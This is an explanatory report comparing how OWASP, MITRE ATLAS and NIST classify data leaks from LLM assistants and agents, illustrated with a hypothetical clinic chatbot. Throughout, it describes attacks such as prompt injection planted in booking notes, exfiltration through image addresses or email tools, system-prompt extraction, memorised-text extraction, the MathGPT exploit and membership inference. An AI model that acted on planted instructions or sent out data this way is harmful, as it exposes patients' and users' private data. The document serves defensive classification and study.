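Retrieved text is harder to classify. Invicti describes hidden context as any material in the context window that the end user cannot see, which would literally include the neighbour's referral letter once the software had retrieved it. SecureFlag's description is narrower, covering instructions and data that shape the model's behaviour and that developers never intend to show to users. The narrower description is more useful because the letter is patient data in the wrong conversation, and the clinic would fix the problem the same way whether or not anyone called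 it hidden context.

In a passage that Invicti quotes, OWASP advises developers to design "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable" and to treat nothing in that context as secret. Passwords should therefore be kept out of it, but a clinic's assistant needs a patient's appointment in its context in order to reschedule it. SecureFlag's version of the advice covers this case by telling developers to assume that users might see whatever the model can see. The clinic's software should therefore load only what the logged-in patient is allowed to read.

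This is stricter than some of OWASP's earlier advice. In its 2025 disclosure entry, OWASP recommended limiting users' access to a system's initial settings. It also suggested adding instructions to the system prompt about which types of data the model should return, but warned that the model might not always follow them. Both measures are reasonable as extra protection, as long as nothing important depends on them.

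### One system prompt, with and without a key

Suppose the clinic's system prompt consists of three instructions: be warm and brief, avoid medical jargon, and never joke about illness. A user asks the assistant to repeat them, and it does.

Under the 2026 list, this is the mildest kind of hidden context exposure. SecureFlag rates a case as informational if the context contains no secrets and no security-relevant logic. It is not sensitive information disclosure, because these instructions are neither confidential nor regulated. A company that had spent months refining a prompt might argue that the wording was proprietary, since a competitor could gain by copying it. That argument has some force, but it is hard to reconcile with OWASP's view that a system prompt should not be considered a secret, and the clinic has nothing to fix either way.

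Now suppose a developer adds an API key, a string of characters that identifies one program to another, so that the assistant can use the booking system. The same user makes the same request and gets the same reply, except that it now includes the key.

The leak now belongs under both entries. Invicti reports that OWASP treats embedded credentials as a sensitive information disclosure in their own right, and SecureFlag rates them at the critical end of the scale for hidden context. The key works from any computer, so the user no longer needs the assistant. If the key opens the whole diary, the user can download every patient's bookings. That is a second disclosure, and it doesn't involve the model, so a team that monitors only the assistant's conversations will not see it. A key with that much access is also a case of excessive permissions. If the user tricked the assistant instead of just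 asking, prompt injection applies too.

If the model were told never to reveal the key, it would still have access to it. OWASP recommends moving such data to a system that the model does not access directly. The assistant would then send a request to change a booking, and separate software would add the key to that request. The clinic also has to cancel the old key, since anyone who copied it can still use it.

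A system prompt that contains a rule about access falls between these two cases. Suppose the clinic's prompt allows staff to see the whole diary and patients to see only their own bookings. Most people could guess this rule, so revealing it discloses nothing sensitive. If the booking system checks who has logged in, the user gains nothing by reading the rule. But if only the model applies the rule, the user has learned that claiming to be staff might give them access to the whole diary.

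OWASP used a similar example in 2025, a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. It suggested that attackers who learned the limit could get around it, which is plausible only if the bank relies on the chatbot to enforce it. Cases like these are the best argument for keeping a separate entry for hidden context. The attacker has learned what to try next, but the disclosure entry does not apply because no sensitive data has left the system.

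### Leaks in the agentic Top 10

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, usually by calling tools. Invicti explains that OWASP uses the LLM list for models that are a component of an application, and the agentic list for models that take actions with tools, keep lasting memory and affect other systems.

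The agentic list has no disclosure entry. Its ten entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, are Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, Identity and Privilege Abuse, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, Unexpected Code Execution, Memory and Context Poisoning, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, Cascading Failures, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, and Rogue Agents. Nearly all of these describe how an agent can go wrong or how someone can subvert it, so leaks fall under whichever failure caused them.

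Data theft through planted instructions usually falls under ASI01. OWASP (2025) gives the example of hidden prompts that turned AI assistants into "silent exfiltration engines", and names EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* likewise treats exfiltration as one possible outcome of a hijacked goal, alongside manipulated output and hijacked workflows.

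Other leaks are spread across the next three entries. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, agents can misuse a legitimate tool because of an ambiguous request or too much access. This could cover a clinic's agent that puts a patient's name into a web search. TechRepublic describes ASI04 as including compromised tools and plugins that expose data. ASI03 includes agents that leak credentials they have inherited from a user or another system. OWASP also used ASI03 for cases where the leak comes first and the leaked credentials allow an agent to operate far beyond its intended scope.

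Some accidental leaks have no obvious place in OWASP's agentic list. When the clinic's assistant told a father about his daughter's appointment, nobody had hijacked the assistant, and it had not misused a tool. ASI06 concerns memory, but Palo Alto Networks describes it as attackers planting false knowledge or triggers. The note about the daughter was true, and the service had stored it in the normal way. The leak clearly belongs under the LLM list's disclosure entry. According to Invicti, OWASP acknowledges that neither list covers everything. A team that used only the agentic list would have to reread every record to count its agents' leaks.

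### The 21 entries of the data security list

Three months later, on 17 March, OWASP (2026) published a much more detailed list, *GenAI Data Security Risks & Mitigations*, which covers data throughout a generative AI system, from training sets to users' prompts and the model's output. Its entries run from DSGAI01 to DSGAI21. OWASP stresses that the list is a taxonomy that follows data through a system, not a Top 10, so the numbers do not indicate rank.

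About half the entries are mainly about disclosure. The table groups ten of them by where the data is and what exposes it. This grouping is based on the entries' names and is not OWASP's own.

| Where the data is | Entry | What lets it out |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | DSGAI01 Sensitive Data Leakage | Any cause |
| Agents' keys and login details | DSGAI02 Agent Identity & Credential Exposure | Software stores or passes on keys where others can read them |
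| AI services outside the organisation | DSGAI03 Shadow AI & Unsanctioned Data Flows | Staff send data to tools that nobody has approved for it |
| Images, sound and video | DSGAI09 Multimodal Capture & Cross-Channel Data Leakage | A recording captures too much, or data moves into a format with weaker protection |
| Conversations and memory | DSGAI11 Cross-Context & Multi-User Conversation Bleed | The service fails to keep users or tasks apart |
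| Embedding store | DSGAI13 Vector Store Platform Data Security | The store has weak access controls |
| Logs | DSGAI14 Excessive Telemetry & Monitoring Leakage | The service records too much, or too many people can read the records |
| Context window | DSGAI15 Over-Broad Context Windows & Prompt Over-Sharing | Software gives the model more than the task needs |
| Weights, embeddings and output | DSGAI18 Inference & Data Reconstruction | Someone works out private data from what the system produces |
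| The model itself | DSGAI20 Model Exfiltration & IP Replication | Someone takes the weights or trains a copy |

A few of the remaining entries can also involve leaks. DSGAI12 covers systems that turn plain-language questions into database queries, and DSGAI19 covers people who review or label data and may see more of it than they should. Others, such as DSGAI17 on data availability, have little to do with disclosure.

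This list separates leaks that the LLM Top 10 groups together. At the clinic, a bug that mixes up two patients' sessions would be DSGAI11, a diary copied into the logs would be DSGAI14, and a tool that gives the model the full diary when it needs only free slots would be DSGAI15. All three can lead to the same LLM02 disclosure. The Samsung leak fits under DSGAI03, which requires only an unsanctioned flow of data, whether or not the code later appeared in an answer.

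DSGAI01, sensitive data leakage, is the only entry whose name could describe most of the other nine. OWASP gives every entry the same structure, with an attack scenario, the attacker's capabilities, the impact, and mitigations at three levels of difficulty. SecureFlag's *Understanding GenAI Data Security Risks* (2026) calls sensitive data leakage the most basic risk, which could mean either that it is the simplest or that the others build on it.

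Some cases under the narrower entries fall outside DSGAI01, so it is not a true parent category. For example, if one patient asks for replies in Spanish and the setting carries over to a stranger's session, two conversations have mixed but nothing sensitive has leaked. Similarly, a clinic may log far too much for years without any unauthorised person reading the logs. Both are still faults, and the team should fix them before they cause a disclosure.

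Most incidents worth reporting involve sensitive data reaching the wrong person, and by the plain meaning of its name, DSGAI01 covers all of those. Few of them fit only DSGAI01. If the assistant tells a patient somebody else's phone number and nobody knows where the number came from, DSGAI01 is the only safe choice. Once an investigator traces the number to a log, a mixed-up session or the training data, a narrower entry fits better. A team that gives each incident only one label will therefore tend to use DSGAI01 for leaks it has not yet explained, and the DSGAI01 count will fall as its investigations improve, even if the number of leaks stays the same. It would be more sensible to file each incident under the narrowest entry that fits and use DSGAI01 as the heading for the total.

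### The case for overlapping categories, and the case against

The main argument for letting categories overlap is that each one leads to a different fix. In one version of the image attack, text in a booking note instructs the assistant to put next week's diary into the address of a picture. Classifying this as injection leads the team to treat patients' notes as untrusted. Classifying it as excessive agency leads to a booking tool that returns only free slots. Classifying it as improper output handling leads to a website that doesn't load pictures from unknown addresses. A team that recorded only "disclosure" might add a filter for names in answers and leave the other three problems unfixed.

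The labels also help assign the work, since different people usually maintain the booking tool and the website. The narrower DSGAI entries do the same for accidental disclosures. Separating patients' sessions and logging less data are different jobs, and the label "sensitive data leakage" does not specify which is needed.

The argument against overlapping labels is that they make counts misleading. Suppose a hospital group records ten leaks that each get four labels (injection, excessive agency, output handling and disclosure) and ten unrelated cases of misinformation that each get one. That makes 50 labels for 20 incidents. A chart of the labels would show disclosure and misinformation at 20 percent each, although each accounts for half of the incidents. Someone who used the chart to divide a budget would probably spend too little on misinformation.

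Using more than one list makes this worse. The LLM, agentic and data security lists together have 41 entries, by OWASP's count, and the diary leak could fit entries in all three. An organisation that scores each risk in a risk register and adds up the results would then count the same leak several times.

Allowing only one label per incident would stop the double counting, but it could hide leaks, just as it may have hidden injections in OWASP's incident data. With ten or more narrow categories to choose from, each could look minor even if leaks were the organisation's most common problem.

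The argument for overlap is stronger, because double counting happens only when a team adds up labels. The team can instead count each incident once, by its result, and record the causes in a separate field. This is a little awkward with OWASP's LLM list, which numbers causes and results in a single series, so the team has to separate them itself. The clinic would record one disclosure, of next week's diary, and list the planted note, the overpowered booking tool and the unchecked image as its causes.

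## Disclosure as an attacker's technique in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE designed ATLAS to describe what attackers do. OWASP's LLM list has one entry for sensitive information disclosure, but ATLAS has several techniques for taking data, grouped under different attacker goals. How to classify a leaked referral letter therefore depends on how someone got it and sometimes on why they wanted it.

### How ATLAS is built

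ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. Its tactics are attackers' goals, such as getting into a system, and its techniques and more specific sub-techniques are methods of reaching them. MITRE also provides mitigations, which make a technique harder to use, and case studies of real incidents and researchers' exercises. One mitigation is to hide or round a model's confidence scores, which estimate how likely each answer is to be right, because attackers can use precise scores to copy a model.

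Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI. The table follows the order in the July 2026 release (MITRE, 2026). The tactics in bold contain the main techniques for finding or taking sensitive data.

| Order | Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
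| 1 | Reconnaissance | Learn about the target's AI before attacking |
| 2 | Resource Development | Make, buy or steal what the attack needs |
| 3 | Initial Access | Get into the system |
| 4 | AI Model Access | Find a way to use or inspect the model |
| 5 | Execution | Run malicious code or instructions |
| 6 | Persistence | Keep a foothold |
| 7 | Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions |
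| 8 | Defense Evasion | Avoid detection |
| 9 | **Credential Access** | Steal account names and passwords |
| 10 | **Discovery** | Find out how the system works |
| 11 | Lateral Movement | Move on to other systems |
| 12 | **Collection** | Gather useful data |
| 13 | AI Attack Staging | Prepare an attack for this particular model |
| 14 | Command and Control | Direct the systems already under attack |
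| 15 | **Exfiltration** | Steal data |
| 16 | Impact | Disrupt, manipulate or destroy systems and data |

ATLAS lists exfiltration near the end of its tactics, presumably because an intruder usually has to get in and find the data first. Attacks on a chatbot can take far fewer steps. A patient with a login to the clinic's assistant could try to extract someone else's letter with a single message.

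MITRE's *Exfiltration* defines this tactic as stealing "AI artifacts or other information about the AI system". Artifacts here include models and datasets, so a patient's referral letter hardly fits the definition. But one technique under the tactic explicitly includes private user data, which suggests the definition is just worded too narrowly.

ATLAS is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics and 66 techniques for September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 16 tactics and 84 techniques for version 5.1.0 in November 2025. The July 2026 release has the same 16 tactics and about 100 techniques, not counting sub-techniques.

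Each technique has an identifier, such as AML.T0057 for LLM Data Leakage. These numbers don't express rank, so they can stay the same when names change. In 2025, MITRE renamed AML.T0053, an entry dating from 2023, from LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. It is therefore safer to refer to ATLAS techniques by identifier, but to OWASP's disclosure entry by name.

### The techniques for taking data

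The table covers the six techniques under Exfiltration, the sub-techniques of one of them, and RAG Credential Harvesting, which belongs to Credential Access. The maturity label describes how much evidence there is that a technique works.

| Technique | Data taken | Route | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | Private user data or proprietary information | Prompts that lead the model to reveal it | Demonstrated |
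| Exfiltration via AI Inference API (AML.T0024) | Private information about training data, or the model itself | Queries to the model | Realized |
| Sub-technique: Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) | Whether a record was in the training data, or general characteristics of that data | Statistics of the model's scores, or a substitute model | Feasible |
| Sub-technique: Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001) | Reconstructed training data | Confidence scores from carefully chosen queries | Feasible |
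| Sub-technique: Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002) | A working copy of the model | Repeated queries, whose answers become training data for the copy | Realized |
| Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) | The system prompt | Prompt injection, or a configuration file | Feasible |
| LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | Private information hidden in a reply | The user's software loads an image, or something similar, from the attacker's server | Demonstrated |
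| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Sensitive information that an agent can reach | A tool that sends or writes data, such as email | Realized |
| Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) | AI artifacts or other information | Conventional methods of stealing data | Realized |
| RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) | Passwords and other credentials in internal documents | A model that can retrieve those documents | Demonstrated |

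Some of these categories are defined by the kind of data taken and others by how it is sent out, so one theft can fit two of them. Suppose text planted in a booking note makes the clinic's assistant look up a password in its documents and put it into the address of an image. Obtaining the password is RAG Credential Harvesting, and sending it out is LLM Response Rendering. If the assistant emailed the password instead, sending it out would be Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation.

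An attacker can also steal data through a tool without manipulating the model. MITRE describes a poisoned email tool that sends the requested message but silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. The assistant behaves correctly, so a team that reviewed only its conversations would find nothing wrong.

Exfiltration via Cyber Means covers conventional theft, such as breaking into the clinic's server and copying its logs. MITRE says very little about it and refers readers to ATT&CK for details.

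The inference API lets people or programs send input to a model and receive its output. Attackers can use it to learn about the training data or to copy the model. MITRE's case studies include an exercise in which researchers at Berkeley used the public interfaces of Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran Translate to build a copy of nearly the same quality. They then used the copy to find inputs that made the Google and Systran websites drop sentences or produce vulgar translations. MITRE classifies this kind of copying as theft, whereas OWASP puts it in the same entry as excessive computing bills.

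MITRE has two entries for obtaining a system prompt, which differ mainly in the attacker's purpose. Extract LLM System Prompt is under Exfiltration, which MITRE justifies by saying that prompts can be valuable intellectual property. The sub-technique System Prompt is under Discovery and covers attackers who want to learn what a system can do and get around its restrictions. The same request and reply could fit either entry, so an analyst reading the log may have to guess whether someone wanted to copy the clinic's prompt or attack its assistant. OWASP's view that a system prompt should not be considered a secret fits the Discovery entry much better.

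### What the maturity labels mean

MITRE introduced the labels in September 2025. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research setting. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system. "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

ATT&CK has a stricter policy than ATLAS. According to MITRE's *Contribute*, it excludes techniques that have worked only in a laboratory or a red team exercise. Under that rule, ATLAS would have to drop LLM Data Leakage. Including such techniques gives defenders more time to prepare, though some may never matter outside research.

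ATLAS labels Exfiltration via AI Inference API "Realized", but of its three sub-techniques, only model extraction has that label. Someone who read only the main entry could wrongly conclude that attackers are known to have used membership inference in real incidents. The labels also do not measure how often a technique occurs or how much damage it does.

The two system prompt entries also have different labels, "Feasible" (the technique has worked only in a laboratory) under Exfiltration and "Demonstrated" (it has worked on a realistic system) under Discovery. The "Feasible" label is probably out of date, because it is hard to see why the purpose of obtaining a prompt would affect where the technique works.

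These details matter because the ATLAS website now has a maturity filter, which Cunningham and Dotter say is meant to help users prioritise. A team that selected only "Realized" would still see conventional theft, model extraction and theft through agents' tools, but not LLM Data Leakage, system prompt extraction, LLM Response Rendering or RAG Credential Harvesting. Those four are most of the techniques that a clinic with a chatbot should test for.

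### LLM Data Leakage and its narrower neighbours

LLM Data Leakage is the closest equivalent in ATLAS to OWASP's disclosure entry, but it requires an attacker who crafts prompts, so reading chat logs in an unprotected database would not count. The technique is otherwise broad. According to MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage*, the information may come from proprietary training data, data sources connected to the model, or other users.

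LLM Data Leakage overlaps with Exfiltration via AI Inference API when the leaked data is training data. For example, researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce memorised text by telling it to repeat "poem" forever. This attack fits LLM Data Leakage because the text appeared in the reply. It also fits the general description of Exfiltration via AI Inference API because the researchers obtained training data by querying a model. It doesn't fit the model inversion sub-technique, which relies on confidence scores.

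For connected sources, the closest technique is Data from AI Services, which falls under Collection and has sub-techniques for RAG databases and agents' tools. When an intruder gathers files on a company's network and later sends them out, collection and removal are separate steps, but in a chat they happen together. If someone words a question to retrieve a neighbour's referral letter, the assistant finds the letter and delivers it in the same reply, so the labels for collection and removal both apply. If the letter contained a password, RAG Credential Harvesting would apply too.

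ATLAS has no narrower technique of this kind for other users' data. It does include stealing a session cookie, the piece of data that keeps a user logged in, and using it to read that user's chat history. But an attacker with the cookie enters the service as the victim and does not need to make the model reveal anything.

A team that has only the label LLM Data Leakage may not know what to fix. A leak from training data requires cleaning the data, one from a connected source requires permission checks, and one from another user's conversation requires better separation between sessions. MITRE could solve this by adding a sub-technique for each source. It did something similar in March 2026 with Cost Harvesting, the technique of deliberately running up a victim's bill. Cost Harvesting now has separate sub-techniques for large numbers of simple queries, expensive individual queries, and wasteful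 use of an agent's tools.

Splitting LLM Data Leakage by source would do little harm. The best argument against it is that people often cannot tell where leaked information came from. If the assistant reveals a stranger's phone number, the number could have come from any of the three sources. In such cases, an analyst could still use the main technique until someone found the source.

Teams also have to work out some defences themselves. Vectra AI points out that organisations can map ATLAS techniques to D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures. D3FEND connects attacks to defences through "artifacts" such as files, accounts and network traffic. MITRE has not yet defined any artifacts for LLM Data Leakage, or for Exfiltration via AI Inference API, LLM Response Rendering and RAG Credential Harvesting.

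### One exercise with five labels

In January 2023, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp tested MathGPT, a public website that used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to answer maths questions. GPT-3 was poor at exact calculation, so the site had the model turn each question into a short program. The site then ran the program and displayed the code with the answer.

Stumpp wrote inputs that made the model produce different programs, which the site also ran. This gave Stumpp access to the host computer's environment variables (settings that programs can read) and the site's GPT-3 API key. Stumpp also carried out a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable. After Stumpp reported the problems, the teams responsible filtered certain prompts and replaced the key.

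The table applies the definitions in ATLAS to MITRE's account of the case.

| What happened | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Stumpp reached the model through a public website | AI-Enabled Product or Service | AI Model Access |
| The inputs overrode the site's instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct | Execution |
| The site ran the resulting programs | Command and Scripting Interpreter | Execution |
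| Stumpp obtained the API key | Unsecured Credentials | Credential Access |
| Stumpp made the site unavailable | Denial of AI Service | Impact |

The labels can all apply at once because each describes a different step. The site's developers could have intervened at several of these steps. For example, if they had kept the key away from the part of the system that ran the programs, the key would have been safe even though the injection worked.

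None of the five labels is LLM Data Leakage. A program retrieved the key from the host computer, so the model did not reveal anything it had been given. Someone who counted leaks by searching for that technique would miss this case, although a secret reached an unauthorized person.

Splitting an attack into steps also helps with Proof Pudding, the copied email filter that OWASP used as an example of disclosure. MITRE calls its case study ProofPoint Evasion, after the researchers' final result. The ATLAS technique Discover AI Model Outputs covers finding scores that users do not need and that developers did not intend them to use, which fits the scores in the email headers well. Training the copy and getting past the real filter are separate techniques, so analysts can classify the attack without deciding whether a single score was sensitive enough to count as a disclosure.

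### Leaks without an attacker

ATLAS's definitions of the leak techniques all involve an adversary, so accidental leaks don't fit naturally. When a father asked the clinic's assistant about his own scan, it told him about his daughter's appointment for contraception. The daughter lost her privacy, but no ATLAS technique describes this kind of leak.

Such leaks are common enough to appear in official advice. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre describes a user who asks a chatbot to summarize customers' emails without noticing that they contain phone numbers and account details. The service may then keep that data. OWASP's data security list has an entry for staff who send data to unapproved tools, but ATLAS has no technique for employees who leak data without malicious intent.

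ATLAS includes mistakes when somebody exploits them. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had a password-protected code repository with a faulty setting that let anyone register an account. In 2020, researchers at the security company spiderSilk got in and found login details and keys to cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples. MITRE lists the researchers as the actor and classes the case as an incident, whereas it classes Stumpp's test of MathGPT as an exercise. The faulty setting was just as dangerous before spiderSilk found it, but MITRE had no actor to record until then.

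The reply to this criticism is that ATLAS is meant to catalogue attacks. Cunningham and Dotter describe it as a knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques, and the word "adversarial" is in its name. They also describe work on emulation, in which defenders imitate known attacks to test their own systems, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. A catalogue of attackers' methods suits that work. Adding accidents would make it less coherent, since a label such as "Realized" would make no sense for a leak that nobody was trying to cause.

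That is a good defence of ATLAS, but it does not justify using ATLAS alone to look for leaks. A clinic that tested every technique in the catalogue might never check what happens when a father asks an ordinary question. Many of the fixes for attacks, such as giving the assistant access to fewer records, would also help with accidental leaks, but the clinic would first have to notice that such leaks were possible.

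Investigators often do not know at first whether there was an attacker. Suppose the clinic's logs show that a patient asked about heart scans, mentioned a surname and received a neighbour's letter. The patient might have worded the question to get the letter, or might have the same surname as the neighbour. If the clinic labelled the case LLM Data Leakage, it would be accusing the patient of an attack before establishing that one had occurred. The clinic should record the disclosure straight away and add an ATLAS technique only if it finds evidence of intent.

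## Disclosure as a privacy attack in the NIST adversarial machine learning taxonomy

Like ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy covers only attacks. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an attacker, so they have no category for the assistant that told a father about his daughter's appointment. They also leave ordinary break-ins, such as the theft of a clinic's logs from a badly secured server, to other cybersecurity taxonomies. The attacks they include exploit the way AI systems learn from data. NIST separates several ways of finding out about training data, which OWASP's LLM list puts under one heading.

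### How NIST sorts attacks

NIST first separates predictive AI from generative AI. A predictive system produces a label or a number, such as a patient's risk of a heart attack. A generative system, such as an LLM, produces content, such as text.

Within each half, the taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen (training or deployment) and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. Most of the top-level classes, shown here with invented examples, are based on the attacker's objective.

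| Class | Identifier | An attack on the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | NISTAML.01 | Planted text sends the assistant into an endless task, so patients cannot book |
| Integrity | NISTAML.02 | Planted text makes the assistant give wrong advice about blood thinners |
| Privacy | NISTAML.03 | Planted text makes the assistant send out next week's diary |
| Misuse (generative AI only) | NISTAML.04 | A user gets around the assistant's restrictions and has it write a fake prescription |
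| Supply chain | NISTAML.05 | A supplier provides a model with a hidden malicious function |

Supply chain attacks are an odd fit because attackers tamper with a model to get into a system, not as an end in itself.

Capabilities are what an attacker can control. For generative AI, these are the training data, the queries, the outside resources the model reads, and the model itself. A patient who chats with the clinic's assistant has query access, while someone who can write in the booking notes has resource control. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the system, to "black-box", where the attacker knows little or nothing about how it works, with "gray-box" cases in between.

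Identifiers from NISTAML.031 to NISTAML.039 all belong to privacy, but the privacy list for generative AI also includes prompt injection (NISTAML.018), indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) and backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023). A search for identifiers beginning with NISTAML.03 would therefore miss a leak that a tester had labelled only as prompt injection.

### The privacy attacks

For generative AI, NIST defines a privacy compromise as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to restricted or proprietary information that is part of the system. This includes the training data, the model's weights, and any sensitive information the model can access, such as a document store. The table separates the main attacks by what the attacker learns.

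| Attack | Identifier | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Data reconstruction | NISTAML.032 | The content of a record, worked out from statistics or from a model |
| Membership inference | NISTAML.033 | Whether a particular record was in the training data |
| Property inference | NISTAML.034 | A fact about the training data as a whole |
| Model extraction | NISTAML.031 | The model's architecture or weights |
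| Training data extraction | NISTAML.038 | Text that the model memorised |
| Prompt extraction | NISTAML.035 | The system prompt |
| Context extraction | NISTAML.038 | Documents or records in the context window |
| Compromising connected resources | NISTAML.039 | Private data that the system can open |
| Leaking information from user interactions | NISTAML.036 | Something the user tells the model |

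Data reconstruction can work without AI. Suppose a clinic reports that the 20 patients in a study have an average age of 61. One patient leaves, and the clinic reports an average of 60 for the other 19. The ages added up to 1,220 before and 1,140 afterwards, so the patient who left is 80. Attacks on models use more complicated mathematics for the same purpose. A related method, model inversion, typically recovers only a representative example of a class, such as a typical face, rather than anyone's actual record.

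Property inference reveals information about the training data as a whole. An attacker might learn that 12 percent of the patients in the data have HIV without learning who they are. The clinic may have wanted to keep that figure confidential.

In training data extraction, the model reproduces text it memorised during training, as in the attack that asked ChatGPT to repeat "poem" forever. Context extraction looks similar in a chat, but the text comes from material the software has just given the model. For example, a patient might word a question to a clinic's chatbot so that it reveals a neighbour's referral letter. Removing the letter from the clinic's document store would stop this, but it would not remove text the model had memorised.

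Prompts and context are often easy to extract. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers used a small set of fixed requests, such as asking a model to repeat the conversation, and recovered more than 60 percent of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. The same requests can extract rows of a database that the model was only supposed to summarise.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim, whereas in the cases above the attacker usually talks to the model. A booking note that makes the assistant send out the diary compromises a connected resource. A note could instead make the assistant ask patients for their date of birth and pass on the answers, which would be a leak from user interactions. The attacker would then obtain data that the clinic's system did not hold until the patient typed it.

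The generative half of NIST's index of these attacks omits model extraction, although NIST's diagram and text both include it. The index also lists "Training Data Attacks" (NISTAML.037) under privacy, but the passage with that number is about tampering with training data and models, so NISTAML.038 is the safer label for extracting memorised text. NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a warning since June 2025 about an error on page x. Both of these problems are on page xi, so the warning presumably refers to something else.

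### Why model extraction counts as a privacy attack

The NIST taxonomy classifies copying a model as a privacy attack, even though someone can do it without learning anything about a person. Vassilev and colleagues explain that they use the label because researchers in the field tend to apply "privacy" to secrets about the model as well as to personal data. NIST discusses generative AI's risks to people, including their privacy, in a separate document, AI 600-1.

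Another argument for the label is practical. An attacker who knows a model's weights and architecture can mount stronger attacks on it, so stealing the model may be a step towards the patients' data. But this doesn't apply to every theft. Researchers have used only queries to work out the width of some commercial LLMs' internal representations and recover one layer of their weights. The companies would rather have kept this information secret, but it doesn't identify any users.

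The best argument against the single label "privacy attack" is that the attacks it covers need different defences. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about one record from a model or a set of statistics. It protects against membership inference and data reconstruction. It offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data rather than the model. Several studies also found that it failed to prevent property inference. A clinic that asked for "protection against privacy attacks" and received differential privacy could easily think it was protected against model extraction and property inference too.

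NIST's narrower terms, "data privacy attacks" and "model privacy attacks", avoid confusing the exposure of data with the exposure of a model. Counts of privacy incidents under the NIST taxonomy should list the two separately, because a healthcare company that has only its model stolen does not have to notify patients.

### How a small advantage can hide a certain identification

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) define membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on a set of records, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from that set or a new one from the same kind of source. The attacker sees the record, queries the model, and guesses whether the record was in the training set.

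Most attacks give each record a score and guess "member" above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) introduced a measure called advantage, which is the difference between them:

advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate

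An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing at random, and an advantage of 1 is perfect.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of 10,000 patients, and an attacker tests those records along with 10,000 from people who were never patients. One attack flags only ten records, all from patients. Its true positive rate is 10/10,000, or 0.001, and its false positive rate is 0, so its advantage, the difference between the two rates, is 0.001. Another attack flags 5,010 patient records and 5,000 of the others, so its advantage is 0.501 − 0.500, which is also 0.001.

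The first attack has identified ten patients with near certainty, while the second is useless because only 50.05 percent of the people it flags are patients. A hospital that saw only the advantage could not tell the attacks apart and would probably dismiss both. Carlini and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1 percent. The first attack would stand out on that measure because it finds its ten patients with no false alarms.

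Advantage also assumes that half of the candidates are members, as *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) points out. If *m* is the true share of members among the candidates, the share of flagged records that really are members is

(*m* × true positive rate) / (*m* × true positive rate + (1 − *m*) × false positive rate)

When members are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct identifications.

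### Membership inference on OLMo 2

Membership inference is hard to test fairly on a language model because researchers often compare old documents from the training data with newer ones that were not in it. An attack can then succeed by detecting differences in topic or style. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) avoided this with an experiment much closer to the membership inference game. It used OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes the model's training data and the order in which the model received it.

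The researchers arranged their own documents in 7,814 pairs, matched for source, length and how predictable they were to the model, and randomly chose one from each pair to use in training. They then repeated a late stage of the model's training, which covers 50 billion tokens, and replaced 0.135 percent of the tokens with the chosen documents. They compared the resulting model with the institute's own, which was otherwise trained on the same data.

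Their main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared only once. The attack measured how much likelier each document was under the new model than under the institute's. In 85 percent of the pairs, the inserted document's likelihood rose more than its partner's. But when the attack used one threshold for all documents, set so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of non-members, it identified only 3.8 percent of members. Both results can hold because documents vary a great deal, and comparing matched partners removes much of that variation.

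No real attacker would have a comparison model that differed only in the inserted documents. A model the institute had trained on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well, but an attacker would need the training data to make one. Without a comparison model, no attack identified more than 1.6 percent of members at the same false positive rate.

By the formula above, a rate of 3.8 percent means that 79 percent of the flagged documents are members if half of the candidates are members. If only one candidate in 500 is a member, the figure falls to 0.8 percent. An insurer that used this attack to look for heart patients among a city's residents would mostly flag the wrong people. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise found that the precision of LiRA, a leading attack, fell substantially when members were realistically rare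 and the models were well trained.

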